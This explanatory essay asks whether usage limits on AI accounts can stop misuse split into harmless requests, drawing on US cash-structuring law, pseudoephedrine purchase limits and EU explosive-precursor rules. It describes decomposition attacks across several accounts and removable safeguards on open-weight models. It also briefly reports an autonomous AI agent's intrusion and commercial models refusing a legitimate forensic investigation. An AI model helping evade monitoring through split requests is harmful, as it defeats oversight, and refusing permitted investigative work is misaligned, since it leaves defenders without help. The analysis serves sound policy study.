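# Can usage limits on AI access stop misuse that is split into harmless pieces?

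## How quantity limits work and how they are split

Companies that sell access to AI models can cap what each account uses, check who holds it, and monitor its requests. A person with a harmful aim can divide the work into requests that each look harmless and send them from several accounts. Usage limits, meaning caps on what one person or account may buy or use in a set period, cannot stop this by themselves. They make misuse more expensive and hinder people who work alone or in a hurry, but anyone able to obtain more accounts can get around them. Monitoring that connects separate requests works better, provided the company can tell which accounts belong together. Neither measure applies to models that people can download and run on their own machines, and the best of these are not far behind the leading models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*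 (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, that they are four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

The problem of split misuse is older than AI. American pharmacies may sell each customer only a limited amount of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine also used to make methamphetamine, and governments restrict some chemicals used in homemade explosives. All such limits work in roughly the same way. The seller counts something (boxes, litres, dollars, requests), links the count to a person, and refuses or reports the sale once the count passes a threshold. Cash is the easiest case to start with because dollars are simple to count and American courts and agencies have described in detail how people split large sums.

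### The $10,000 cash rule

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a US bank must send the Treasury a report when a customer's cash transactions come to more than $10,000 in a day. According to *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, the bank adds together smaller transactions made on the same day. It also takes the person's Social Security number and a driving licence or other government document, even from someone who has no account there. Handling large sums of cash is legal, and the bank files its report whatever the reason for the transaction.

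FinCEN's leaflet also gives examples of what customers may not do. John sells his truck for $15,000, deposits $7,500 with one bank employee in the morning, and returns later to deposit the other $7,500 with a different employee. If the bank keeps its records properly, his attempt fails because the same person made both deposits on the same day. Jane needs $18,000 for her wood-carving business, and cashes a $9,000 cheque on Monday and another on Tuesday. Neither day's total exceeds the limit, so a daily count does not detect the split. Both have committed the offence of structuring, which is dividing a purchase or transaction so that each part stays under a limit.

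Drug traffickers did this on a larger scale by hiring helpers, who became known as "smurfs" after the cartoon characters. Smurfing is structuring in which many people each buy or deposit a permitted amount for one organiser. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Smurf-Buster Role Makes Banks Edgy* (1985), law enforcement officials estimated that a good smurf could visit 20 banks and convert $150,000 into cashier's cheques in a day, usually for a 3% commission. In March 1985, a federal court in Los Angeles convicted seven people of laundering $9.1 million through more than 500 bank branches.

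Prosecutors had trouble with such cases because keeping every transaction under the line looked much like obeying the law. In its October 1984 interim report, *The Cash Connection*, the President's Commission on Organized Crime complained that a launderer who complied with the reporting rules could not be prosecuted without proof of some other federal crime. A member of a cocaine ring frequently withdrew $10,000 from each of several branches of a Kentucky bank on the same day, and the bank never alerted the police. Structuring was not a crime in several appeals circuits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, and Congress made it one in October 1986. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Both maximums double if the sums exceed $100,000 in twelve months or if the structuring accompanies another crime.

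The offence depends on purpose. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, in the U.S. Code, covers people who act "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The law more or less has to consider purpose because the act itself can be innocent, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows how awkward that becomes. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from blackjack and brought a bag of cash to pay. When the casino explained that it would have to report the payment, Ratzlaf went to local banks in the casino's limousine and bought cashier's cheques for $9,500 each. At some banks, Ratzlaf and his wife asked for one cheque each, then cancelled when they learned that the bank would file a report. A few weeks later, Ratzlaf gave cash to three other people to buy more cheques.

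Five of the nine justices reversed the conviction. They held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, partly because ordinary people split transactions too. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to lower the odds of a tax audit, and other depositors might fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The justices also cited an 1873 ruling that found nothing unlawful in paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to avoid a two-cent stamp duty. Congress undid the decision within the year, and since September 1994 intent to evade the report has been enough for a conviction. But a court has time and witnesses to help it determine intent, while a bank employee sees only a customer with $9,500.

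Banks have therefore had to add up related cash transactions across branches since 1987, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. They must do this both for the person at the counter and for anyone that person is acting for. They must also report deposits that look designed to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. This is laborious. One large bank told the auditors that it records who is at the counter for any transaction of $500 or more, in case later visits push the day's total past $10,000.

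### What a limit needs

A limit of this kind can hold only if three things are true, and the cash rule falls short on each.

The quantity the seller counts has to track the harm. Drug dealers handle large amounts of cash, but so do grocery shops and petrol stations, and about 60% of the reports filed over a ten-year period involved businesses. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's database. Some agencies also search copies on their own systems, which this figure leaves out. Inflation has weakened the link between reportable amounts of cash and crime, because the Treasury set the reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it. GAO calculates that an equivalent threshold in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and that a threshold rising with inflation would have cut the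 number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

The limit also has to count all of one person's transactions together. A single bank could often do this, and the Ratzlafs could not get two cheques from the same branch without a report. But each bank kept its own tally, so the count missed transactions split across banks. Organisers can also avoid the count by using smurfs, helpers who make transactions for them. If a smurf shows a genuine licence and doesn't mention the organiser, the bank records the transaction under the smurf's name and can't count it towards the organiser's total.

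For a limit to work, there must also be no other source nearby. As banks grew more careful in the 1980s, federal officials began to scrutinize casinos, brokerages and currency exchanges. The President's Commission on Organized Crime described a Baltimore heroin trafficker whose group took $118,000 to an Atlantic City casino, stayed several days without gambling, and left with cheques. The commission recommended putting casinos under the same reporting rules as banks. When buyers or producers move to another source, method or place because one is restricted, this is called displacement, and it strongly shaped what happened after the United States limited pseudoephedrine.

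### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose an organiser needs N units of something, and each person may buy L units in a set period. The organiser then needs N/L buyers, rounded up. If finding, paying and managing each buyer costs c, the limit adds c × N/L to the organiser's costs, or c/L per unit. For example, if N = 100, L = 10 and c = $50, the organiser needs ten buyers, which adds $500, or $5 per unit.

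An organiser can get around a per-person limit by paying more buyers. If the limit is 10 units each, twenty buyers bring in 200 units and a hundred bring in 1,000. The limit therefore works like a tax, and it stops the scheme only if the tax exceeds what the goods are worth to the organiser. It caps the total only for someone with no helpers, no second identity and no time to wait, because a person acting alone can still collect T × L units over T periods, where L is the limit per period.

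Separate tallies weaken the limit further. If m sellers each apply it without sharing records, one buyer can collect m × L, and the organiser needs only N/(m × L) people. The Los Angeles figures fit this quite well. A smurf who converts $150,000 a day at 20 banks leaves an average of $7,500 at each, well under the limit. Converting $9.1 million would take one smurf about 61 days, and a 3% commission would come to $273,000, which is a substantial sum but a weak deterrent to someone holding $9.1 million in cocaine proceeds.

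The commission leaves out the risk of getting caught. If each of the N/L buyers has an independent chance p of getting caught and leading the police to the organiser, the whole scheme escapes with probability (1 − p)^(N/L). If p is 5%, ten buyers get through about 60% of the time and twenty buyers about 36%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real helpers are not independent of one another. According to the police, smurfing groups were often families because the work required trust, and one arrest could expose everybody. Still, the risk does rise with the number of buyers, which suggests that a limit works partly by forcing an organiser to involve more people whom somebody might notice. The Los Angeles investigation began when an officer at one of the banks became suspicious and called the tax authorities.

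Lowering L may not stop splitting. Halving it doubles the number of buyers or visits needed, and something similar happened to money launderers without any change in the law. The A Way with Words dictionary entry *smurfing* quotes a March 1985 *Business Week* article reporting that bank tellers had grown wary of deposits just under $10,000. Launderers had cut their deposits to $7,000 and even $5,000, and the smurfs kept up even though this made the job much bigger.

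A lower threshold also catches more people who have done nothing wrong, and US policy is moving in both directions. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a requirement that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The same month, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering higher thresholds for banks, with some allowance for how long a bank has known the customer. The second idea is in effect an attempt to tie the count more closely to the person, so that the threshold matters less. For an AI provider, c in the formula is the cost to a customer of one more account, and if c is close to zero, a small L does little.

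### From dollars to requests

A bank that sees every piece of a structured deposit can add them up because they are all cash. Task splitting, which research papers call decomposition, means dividing a harmful task into AI requests that each look harmless. Unlike the deposits, these requests may have nothing obvious in common.

A woman suspects that her friends are planning a surprise party. None of them would tell her if she asked directly, so she asks one friend whether he is free on Saturday, another which bakery is good for large cakes, and her brother whether she can borrow his car that evening. People ask questions like these every day for other reasons, but together the answers give the secret away. Her friends could protect it by telling each other what she had asked, but only if they realised that the questions were connected. Even that might not help if she had strangers ask for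 her.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) describes the same difficulty for AI services. Each part of a harmful task can be permissible, and harmless users ask for the same parts. Refusing a part may therefore hurt an innocent customer, while answering it may give a misuser the missing piece. Research since 2024 has shown that task splitting works. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* found that harmful tasks divided between models sometimes succeeded about ten times as often as the same tasks given to a single model.

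Whether a provider can act against split misuse depends first on where the model runs. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers. With API access, the model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse, record and count every request, much as a pharmacist can with sales of cold medicine. Refusals sometimes block legitimate users. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, was investigating an intrusion into its systems by an autonomous AI agent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that the company's staff first turned to leading models behind commercial APIs, which refused to help because the evidence contained real attack commands.

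Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and run it without the developer seeing the use. That suited the investigators, who also wanted to keep the evidence away from outside companies. It also helps misusers, because no seller is counting how much they use the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems where nobody monitors them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible, meaning that the developer cannot take the files back. It puts the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

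## Pseudoephedrine: purchase limits, group buying and the move to imports

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that small American methamphetamine producers have depended on for decades. It is therefore a precursor, a chemical with ordinary uses that people can also turn into a drug or an explosive. The United States has tried three ways of keeping it from producers. Congress capped how much each customer may buy, many states then combined the pharmacies' separate tallies into one count, and Oregon and Mississippi for some years required a doctor's prescription instead. Police records of the labs found throughout this period give a rough measure of what each step achieved.

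### The limits of 2005

Congress was slow to restrict small retail sales. Its precursor laws of 1988, 1993, 1996 and 2000 dealt mostly with bulk powder, suppliers and larger sales, and each left some products unregulated. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) reports that methamphetamine producers switched each time to whatever remained unregulated, and ended up buying ordinary cold medicine. In 2004, when Oklahoma became the first state to restrict retail sales, police across the country reported 24,155 methamphetamine lab incidents. An incident can be a working lab, a dump site, or a find of chemicals or glassware.

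Thirty-five states passed such laws between 2004 and 2006, and the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in 2006, set a national minimum. A customer may buy up to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine in a day and 9 grams in 30 days, across all visits. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The customer shows an identity document, writes their name, address and the time of sale in a logbook, and signs it. The seller checks the name against the document and records the product and quantity.

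The monthly limit of nine grams is plenty for treating a cold. Sales figures in GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a study of these rules, imply that the average box held just under two grams in 2011, so a customer could buy four boxes a month without reaching the limit. Paper logbooks had the same problem as the banks' records. Each pharmacy's logbook covered only its own sales, so a person could buy the monthly maximum at five pharmacies, 45 grams in total, without any one logbook showing a violation. Police could discover this only by going from pharmacy to pharmacy and comparing the logbooks.

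### One log for many pharmacies

Electronic logs close that gap, and the main one is the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx). When a customer asks for the medicine, the pharmacist enters the customer's identifying details and the number of grams. The system adds the new sale to the customer's earlier purchases at any pharmacy in any member state and compares the totals with the daily and monthly limits. If either total would be too high, it displays an alert to stop the sale. Otherwise the sale goes ahead and counts toward the customer's limits at every other pharmacy in those states. A pharmacist threatened with violence can override the alert, and the system records that sale as over the limit.

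Seventeen states used NPLEx at the end of 2012. By 2021, 37 did, according to CHPA (2021), the trade association of the companies that make the medicine. Those companies pay for the log, and states get it free. The companies have a commercial reason to pay, since the log keeps their product on sale without a prescription. GAO noted that the funding might not last.

In 2011 the system allowed about 15.5 million purchases in 11 states and blocked about 435,000, or 2.7% of attempts. In the first seven months of 2012, with 17 states taking part, it blocked 2.6%. The Tennessee Comptroller (2014), the state's auditor, reported 2% for Tennessee that year. Some of these blocks were unrelated to quantity, because the system also rejects customers who are too young or have been convicted of making methamphetamine.

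A purchase is blocked when somebody tries to go over the limit under a single name. Ten people who each stop at nine grams produce no blocks, so a low block rate could mean either that hardly anyone is diverting the medicine or that the people diverting it are well organised.

The log also helps police investigate people they already suspect. A narcotics task force in Tennessee put a watch on one suspect, got an email when he bought pseudoephedrine, and worked out that he had sold it to a producer in Mississippi. Officers in other states told GAO that they still found most labs through informants, hotlines and traffic stops, and then used the log to gather evidence.

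Blocking has a cost here that I would not have guessed from the design, as officials in Indiana and Tennessee found.

Both states had earlier used logs that allowed sales over the limit and reported them to the police, who could then seek a warrant. Once NPLEx began refusing those sales, the buyers stopped exceeding the limit, and the police no longer got their names or grounds for a search.

### Labs fell, then came back

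GAO took its figures from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), whose seizure database held nearly 149,000 lab incidents for 2002 to 2011. It also interviewed officials in four states that used electronic logs (Iowa, Kentucky, Missouri and Tennessee) and two that required prescriptions (Oregon and Mississippi). The table gives the DEA's counts for the country and for the states most relevant to the argument.

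| | Rule | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Purchase limits | 24,155 | 17,866 | 6,951 | 12,971 | 15,314 | 13,530 |
| Kentucky | Electronic log from 2008 | 622 | 616 | 310 | 743 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | Electronic log from 2006 | 914 | 329 | 114 | 784 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | Electronic log from 2006 | 2,369 | 1,751 | 603 | 1,494 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
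| Oregon | Prescription from 2006 | 632 | 232 | 43 | 17 | 21 | 11 |
| Washington | No prescription rule | 962 | 547 | 240 | 70 | 46 | 33 |
| Mississippi | Prescription from 2010 | 561 | 359 | 182 | 960 | 937 | 321 |

Meth lab incidents fell by 71% between 2004 and 2007, and law enforcement officials credited mainly the sales restrictions. The number then more than doubled in three years. The lower figure for 2011 probably reflects a drop in reporting. Police report labs to the DEA mainly because the DEA pays for the cleanup, and it had no cleanup money from February to October that year.

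Officials blamed the rise on two things. The first was a simpler way of making the drug in small amounts, which spread from 2007 and used less pseudoephedrine. More than 87% of the labs seized from 2008 to 2011 with a recorded capacity could make less than two ounces. The legal allowance had not changed, but people could now make more of the drug with it. A limit in grams becomes weaker when the harm requires fewer grams, unless regulators lower the limit too.

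The second was smurfing. Producers recruited relatives, friends, students, elderly people and homeless people to buy what the law allowed. Larger groups sold to brokers, who often resold to Mexican trafficking organisations with big labs in California. A box that cost $7 or less in a pharmacy resold for $30 to $100. At about two grams a box, that is a markup of roughly $12 to $48 per gram. This markup is the "tax" that the per-person limit put on organisers, and producers paid it even though it was high.

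False identity documents weakened the count further. In 2012 a traffic stop in Tennessee exposed a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy over 664 grams. The log had blocked one of their purchases, for 2.4 grams. Eight people with genuine licences could have bought 648 grams in nine months without breaking the limit, so the false names may have done more to hide the buyers than to increase the total. The false names also made the log unreliable as evidence, so prosecutors began to want witnesses or surveillance before bringing charges, which takes far more police time than reading a database.

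GAO concluded that electronic tracking enforced the limits but had not reduced lab incidents. In Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee, the three states that had used it longest, incidents in 2011 reached their highest level since the sales restrictions began. Incidents might have risen even more without the logs, so this is weaker evidence against tracking than it seems. Tennessee is also a poor test of blocking, because it did not join NPLEx until January 2012 and its earlier log only gave police leads.

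Comparing states gives limited evidence on whether tracking works. The Tennessee Comptroller (2013) found that meth lab trends in four states with several years of statewide tracking did not differ from those in other high-production states. Tennessee's pseudoephedrine sales fell by only about 2% in the year it adopted the NPLEx sales log, though they were a further 10% lower in the first three quarters of 2013. The drop would probably have been bigger if the log had been cutting off a large diverted supply.

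### Prescriptions in Oregon and Mississippi

Requiring a prescription replaces a purchase limit with a professional's decision about a particular person, much as a licence for a powerful AI model might. Oregon began requiring prescriptions for pseudoephedrine in July 2006 and Mississippi in July 2010, and 63 cities and counties in Missouri had done the same by the end of 2012. Neither Oregon nor Mississippi capped the amount a doctor could prescribe, and patients could often get a prescription by telephone.

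Raw counts of incidents fell sharply. Oregon's dropped from 232 in 2005 to 11 in 2011, and Mississippi's from 937 in 2010 to 321 in 2011. In south-eastern Missouri, where most of the local rules applied, incidents fell by nearly half from 2010 to 2011, while they rose 7% in the state as a whole. Police chiefs and drug officials in Oregon and Mississippi told GAO that the prescription rule was responsible for much of the decline.

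Incidents also fell in neighbouring states, which makes it harder to attribute the declines in Oregon and Mississippi to their prescription laws. Washington never required a prescription, yet its incidents fell by 94% between 2005 and 2011, against 95% in Oregon. California's fell by 76%. Between 2009 and 2011, incidents fell by 67% in Mississippi and by 54% to 57% in Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana, although Tennessee's rose. The lack of DEA cleanup money would have lowered the 2011 count in all of these states. Arkansas had also tightened its law that year, so its decline is harder to compare with Mississippi's.

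GAO tried to isolate the rule's effect with a difference-in-differences model, which takes the change in Oregon from before the rule to after it and subtracts the change over the same period in states without the rule. After adjusting for factors including region, demographics, distance from Mexico, policing and drug arrests, GAO estimated that the rule reduced Oregon's rate of lab incidents by 97%.

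There are reasons to doubt that number. Oregon ended 2011 with 4.7% of its 2005 incidents and Washington with 6.0%, so comparing Oregon with Washington alone gives an extra fall of only about a fifth. GAO cautioned that Oregon's rate was already low and declining, and that its model might leave out relevant factors. In a second test, GAO compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states. The result was in the same direction, but the mix matched Oregon's earlier history too poorly to show the size of the effect. Two studies from 2012 had reached different conclusions, and GAO attributed the differences to the studies' methods and the dates on which they took their data.

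Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker used the same artificial-comparison method in Mississippi and also concluded that prescription-only laws can reduce the number of small labs. They found no evidence of an effect on methamphetamine prices, and they doubted that such laws would change use much, since production could move out of state. Prescription-only laws probably reduced the number of local labs by more than a purchase limit alone, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

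Buyers could also cross the state border. From October 2011 to August 2012, people with Oregon IDs made more than 30,000 purchases of pseudoephedrine in neighbouring states. Whenever Oregon police could trace the medicine behind a lab incident, it had come from one of those states. People with Mississippi IDs made over 172,000 purchases in Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee in about two years. Many of them were presumably treating colds, but the loophole was large compared with the roughly 191,000 units that Mississippi pharmacies supplied in all of 2011. Arkansas and Alabama later closed much of it with laws that barred sales to Mississippi residents who had no prescription.

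There was much less evidence of people obtaining prescriptions dishonestly, probably because it was easier to buy pseudoephedrine in a neighboring area. Officials in Oregon and Mississippi knew of no lab that had used pseudoephedrine from a forged prescription, a corrupt doctor or a patient visiting several doctors. Investigators in one Missouri county had found prescribed pseudoephedrine in at least three lab incidents, but no evidence that anyone had obtained it illegally.

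### What happened to methamphetamine use

Having fewer labs does not necessarily mean there is less methamphetamine. The best evidence that cutting off a precursor can reduce use comes from an earlier and much larger disruption in mid-1995, when the federal government interrupted the supply of precursors further up the chain. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracked the aftermath using prices, hospital records, treatment admissions and arrests.

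The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines dropped by half and treatment admissions by 35%. Use among people under arrest fell by 55%, and felony methamphetamine arrests by 50%, though there was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. But prices returned to their old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, attributes the recovery to the many ways suppliers can find new manufacturing processes.

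Eighteen months of lower harm is worth having. But the 1995 shock was unusually large and sudden, and a study of one shock over time cannot easily rule out other changes in the same months. The retail limits offered a better test because states adopted them on different dates. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg used those dates to compare states month by month, and the core of their model is short:

Y(s,t) = β × law(s,t) + a(s) + g(t) + error

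Here Y is the outcome in state s and month t, such as the number of labs that police discovered. The law term is 0 before a state's restrictions and 1 afterwards. The term a(s) accounts for lasting differences between states, and g(t) accounts for anything that happened across the whole country in a given month. The coefficient β is the remaining change that followed each state's own law. In the main version, which also allows each state its own trend, β was about −5 labs a month, a 36% fall from an average of 13.9.

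The national decline had begun before most of the laws, so they explain only part of the 71% fall in GAO's figures. The estimated reduction due to the laws was 32% for labs that could make less than two ounces and 54% for those making two to eight ounces. For larger labs it was 22%, which was not distinguishable from chance. Weighting each lab by its capacity gives an estimated cut of about a quarter in domestic production capacity.

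Dobkin and colleagues found no matching change among users. Depending on the version of the model, the estimated effect on price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89 per gram, against an average of $49. None of the estimates was statistically significant. Purity, if anything, rose slightly. Positive workplace drug tests showed no change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out one of more than about 10%. Hospital tests and drug arrests showed no clear change either, though those estimates were less precise.

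The likely reason is that small American labs were a minor supplier. The DEA estimated that they supplied 35% of the methamphetamine Americans consumed in 2004, and expected their share to fall back towards 20%. If the laws removed a quarter of the labs' output, they cut the total supply by about 5% to 9%, which importers could easily replace.

The study's lab data end in March 2008, before most of the rise that GAO recorded, so the 36% describes the period before smurfing was fully established. The model also could not detect a fall in use that occurred in all states at once, because g(t) absorbs every nationwide change. Big retail chains announced nationwide restrictions around August 2005, which might have hidden some of the effect. An analysis of only the 22 states that had acted earlier gave much the same results.

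Economists disagree about whether the retail limits reduced harm among users. D'Este, at the University of Warwick, links the limits to lower crime and argues that they contained the methamphetamine epidemic. This seems to conflict with the unchanged drug arrests, but drug arrests and overall crime are different measures, so both results could be right.

### Imports took over

Some production seems to have moved to Mexico as the state laws came in. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine that officers seized at the south-western border rose by 19%, and the number of labs seized in Mexico rose by 35%. Dobkin and colleagues cite an official estimate that the share of methamphetamine from large labs, mostly in Mexico, fell from 80% to 65% just before the laws and returned to 80% afterwards. Seizures depend on police effort as well as supply, so these figures are suggestive at best,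 but they are all consistent with a move to Mexico.

Mexico then restricted its own pseudoephedrine imports in steps, starting in 2005. The Department of Justice reported in its 2010 drug threat assessment that Mexican methamphetamine production fell in 2007 and 2008. After that, producers got around the controls with methods that did not need pseudoephedrine, and flows into the United States rose again.

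The gap in between is the strongest evidence that precursor controls can affect use. R&D World reported a study which found that the number of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year fell by about half a million, or 35%, after a Mexican chemical company closed in March 2007. The number generally stayed below its earlier level until the study period ended in December 2014. American labs were also at their low point in 2007, so for a short time both the local source and the main foreign one were disrupted, and users may have had no other supply. Other things could also have reduced use in those years, but the timing fits this explanation.

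Controls can also change who makes the drug. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* studied the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market. It found no clear improvement in arrests or non-fatal poisonings after the country regulated precursors. The limit was hardest on the people least able to find another supplier, and the study found a growing role for organised crime and foreign nationals.

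Because of imports, the US methamphetamine supply now barely depends on pharmacy sales. The price of methamphetamine has fallen so low that it may have drawn users away from cocaine (Brookings, 2024). Dobkin and colleagues counted nearly 1,000 deaths associated with methamphetamine in 2005, which they thought was well below the true number. In 2023, about 35,000 people died of overdoses involving methamphetamine or similar stimulants, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Many of those deaths also involved fentanyl, so the rise does not reflect methamphetamine supply alone. Still, the purchase limit of nine grams a month clearly did not contain the drug.

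### The value of fewer labs and the cost to buyers

Even so, people who live near a lab benefit when it closes. Labs burn and explode, and they leave toxic waste in flats, motel rooms and cars. The DEA's records list more than 21,000 children affected by labs from 2002 to 2011. Tennessee alone removed 1,625 children from homes with labs between 2007 and 2011, and their foster care cost about $70 million. Cleaning up an ordinary lab costs between $2,500 and $10,000, not including the cost of making the building habitable again.

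Oregon's spending on lab cleanup fell from about $580,000 in 2005 to $43,000 in 2011, and by the time of GAO's study the state had not removed a child from a home with a working lab since 2007. In Mississippi, the number of children whom officials classed as endangered by drugs fell by 81% in the first year of the prescription rule. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, for the same reasons that labs declined in neighbouring states. None of it depended on people using less methamphetamine, which remained widely available in Oregon throughout. The rules therefore appear more successful when judged by the harm from making the drug than by the harm from using it.

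The measures behind these gains also burden ordinary buyers. Purchase limits add a modest burden, since buyers must queue at the pharmacy counter, show identification and have the purchase recorded in a database that police can search. Requiring a prescription adds a greater one. In Mississippi, pharmacies other than Walmart, which does not share its sales figures, supplied about 749,000 units of pseudoephedrine in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, a fall of 74%. The Tan Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013) summarises an industry-backed study that had predicted a fall of 83% if the whole country required prescriptions, with roughly 60 million people going without treatment for colds or allergies.

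It is unclear how many Mississippians went without. Sales of phenylephrine, the decongestant that manufacturers offer as a substitute, fell slightly, which suggests that most had not switched to it. Some of the pseudoephedrine previously sold in Mississippi had probably been going to labs, and some people were now buying it in Alabama. Others may have decided that the substitute didn't work. GAO relied on a 2007 review that judged phenylephrine effective at the usual dose, but in 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed removing it from oral cold medicines because it does not relieve congestion. Buyers therefore lost more than GAO could have known. Even so, pharmacy boards and consumer groups reported few complaints in either state, and doctors' associations saw no great increase in work.

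Oregon still gave up its prescription requirement. The state Senate voted 27 to 2 for repeal in June 2021, and the Portland Tribune noted that Oregon would be the last state to drop the requirement. Legislators had discussed the electronic log that other states were using (Droppers, 2021, *HB 2648 Staff Measure Summary*). Since January 2022, adults in Oregon have been able to buy the medicine with a photo ID, within the usual 3.6-gram and 9-gram limits. The country has therefore settled on the version of the rule that burdens buyers least, although GAO had found that it did little to stop smurfing. Most methamphetamine was coming from abroad, so the stricter version had less domestic production left to prevent.

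New Zealand made a similar choice. It had required prescriptions for pseudoephedrine since 2011, and in 2024 it let pharmacists sell the drug without one again. In *The price of meth has been plunging in NZ*, an article in The Spinoff, Wilkins, Rychert and van der Sanden report that wastewater tests showed methamphetamine use doubling late that year, but they don't connect the increase to the rule change. They point out that methamphetamine had been getting cheaper for seven years, despite record seizures, and consider new supply from Mexican cartels the most convincing explanation. Most of that fall in price came while pseudoephedrine still required a prescription.

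## Explosive precursors: licences and suspicious-purchase reports

A methamphetamine producer has to keep buying pseudoephedrine, so a running total of purchases will eventually look suspicious. Someone planning a bombing may need to buy precursors only once. The chemicals are in ordinary cleaning, gardening and beauty products, and the amount needed for an attack can be similar to what a gardener or a small firm might buy. Missing one case also matters more, because a single bomber can kill dozens of people, while a single meth lab adds little to the national supply.

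Purchase limits barely hinder such a buyer. If the amount needed is within one person's limit, the attacker doesn't have to split the purchase or recruit helpers who might talk. Hübelbauer (2026), in *Preparing Bomb Attacks by Exploiting Professional User Status*, cites figures from Europol, the EU's police agency, showing that lone actors were behind 20 of the 24 jihadist attacks recorded in the EU in 2024. A regulator could set the limit low enough to hinder lone attackers, but it would then mostly stop gardeners and hobbyists.

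Attackers are also very rare among buyers. Europol counted 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024, of which 11 were bombings. Suppose, for illustration, that customers make ten million purchases of precursors in a year, ten of them for an attack. If shop staff report nine of those ten and one in every thousand innocent purchases, the police get about 10,000 reports, nine of them about planned attacks. The one in a thousand is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, fewer than 1% of the reports would concern an attacker.

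Regulators have therefore paid less attention to running totals than to who is buying and whether the purchase makes sense for that person.

### The European rules

The EU made precursors a policy priority in 2008, three years after bombers used homemade explosives in London. Its first law on them, Regulation 98/2013, applied from September 2014. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2013/98*, the law had two lists of chemicals. The public could not buy, possess or use those on the first list above a set strength. Sellers had to report suspicious transactions involving chemicals on either list, along with significant thefts and disappearances.

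Member states could soften the ban either by licensing individual buyers or by keeping a register. Under the register, the customer showed identification and the seller recorded the sale. This was the closest European equivalent of the American pharmacy logbook.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, reviewed the results in 2017 and 2018. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) reproduces its findings. The amount of precursors on sale to the public had fallen, and member states were receiving more reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. But terrorists were still making explosives from precursors, and had used such explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, and Manchester and London's Parsons Green in 2017.

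The Commission said that registers neither deterred criminals nor prevented them from getting the chemicals. A register mainly helps the police trace a buyer afterwards, which is little deterrent to somebody who is prepared to die in the attack.

It also found that companies could buy chemicals they had no professional need for, that some sellers did not know they had any duties, and that some countries did not inspect sellers systematically. It found that the rules differed too much from place to place. Some criminals had tried to buy in countries with looser rules, or online, where sellers did not always apply the law. Pharmacies with separate logbooks had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

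The rise in reports is harder to interpret. More people may have been trying to buy precursors for bad reasons, or sellers may have become more alert. The Commission's evaluation credits the law with raising awareness, which favours the second explanation, but the number of reports alone cannot distinguish between them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced the first law and has applied since February 2021. It abolished the register option, so member states must now either ban public sales of the restricted chemicals or license buyers. They cannot issue licences for some of the chemicals. According to EUbusiness, they must carry out security screening, including a criminal background check, before issuing a licence. The regulation also restricted two more chemicals, one of them ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser.

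Only eight of the 27 member states issue licences. Hübelbauer describes Austria's demanding procedure. The applicant goes to the district authority in person with photo identification and explains what the chemical is for and where they will lock it up. An independent expert has to certify that the need is real, that the quantity is realistic, and that no weaker product or other chemical would do. The authority then has to find positive reasons to consider the applicant reliable, and a lack of evidence against them is not enough.

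Even this procedure depends on records that may be incomplete. Authorities can request an EU citizen's convictions through a shared system, and other countries have ten working days to answer. The equivalent system for non-EU citizens was due in 2022 and was still under development in 2025. Until it works, an Austrian official who wants a non-EU citizen's full record has to ask each of the 26 other member states, and Hübelbauer doubts that officials always do.

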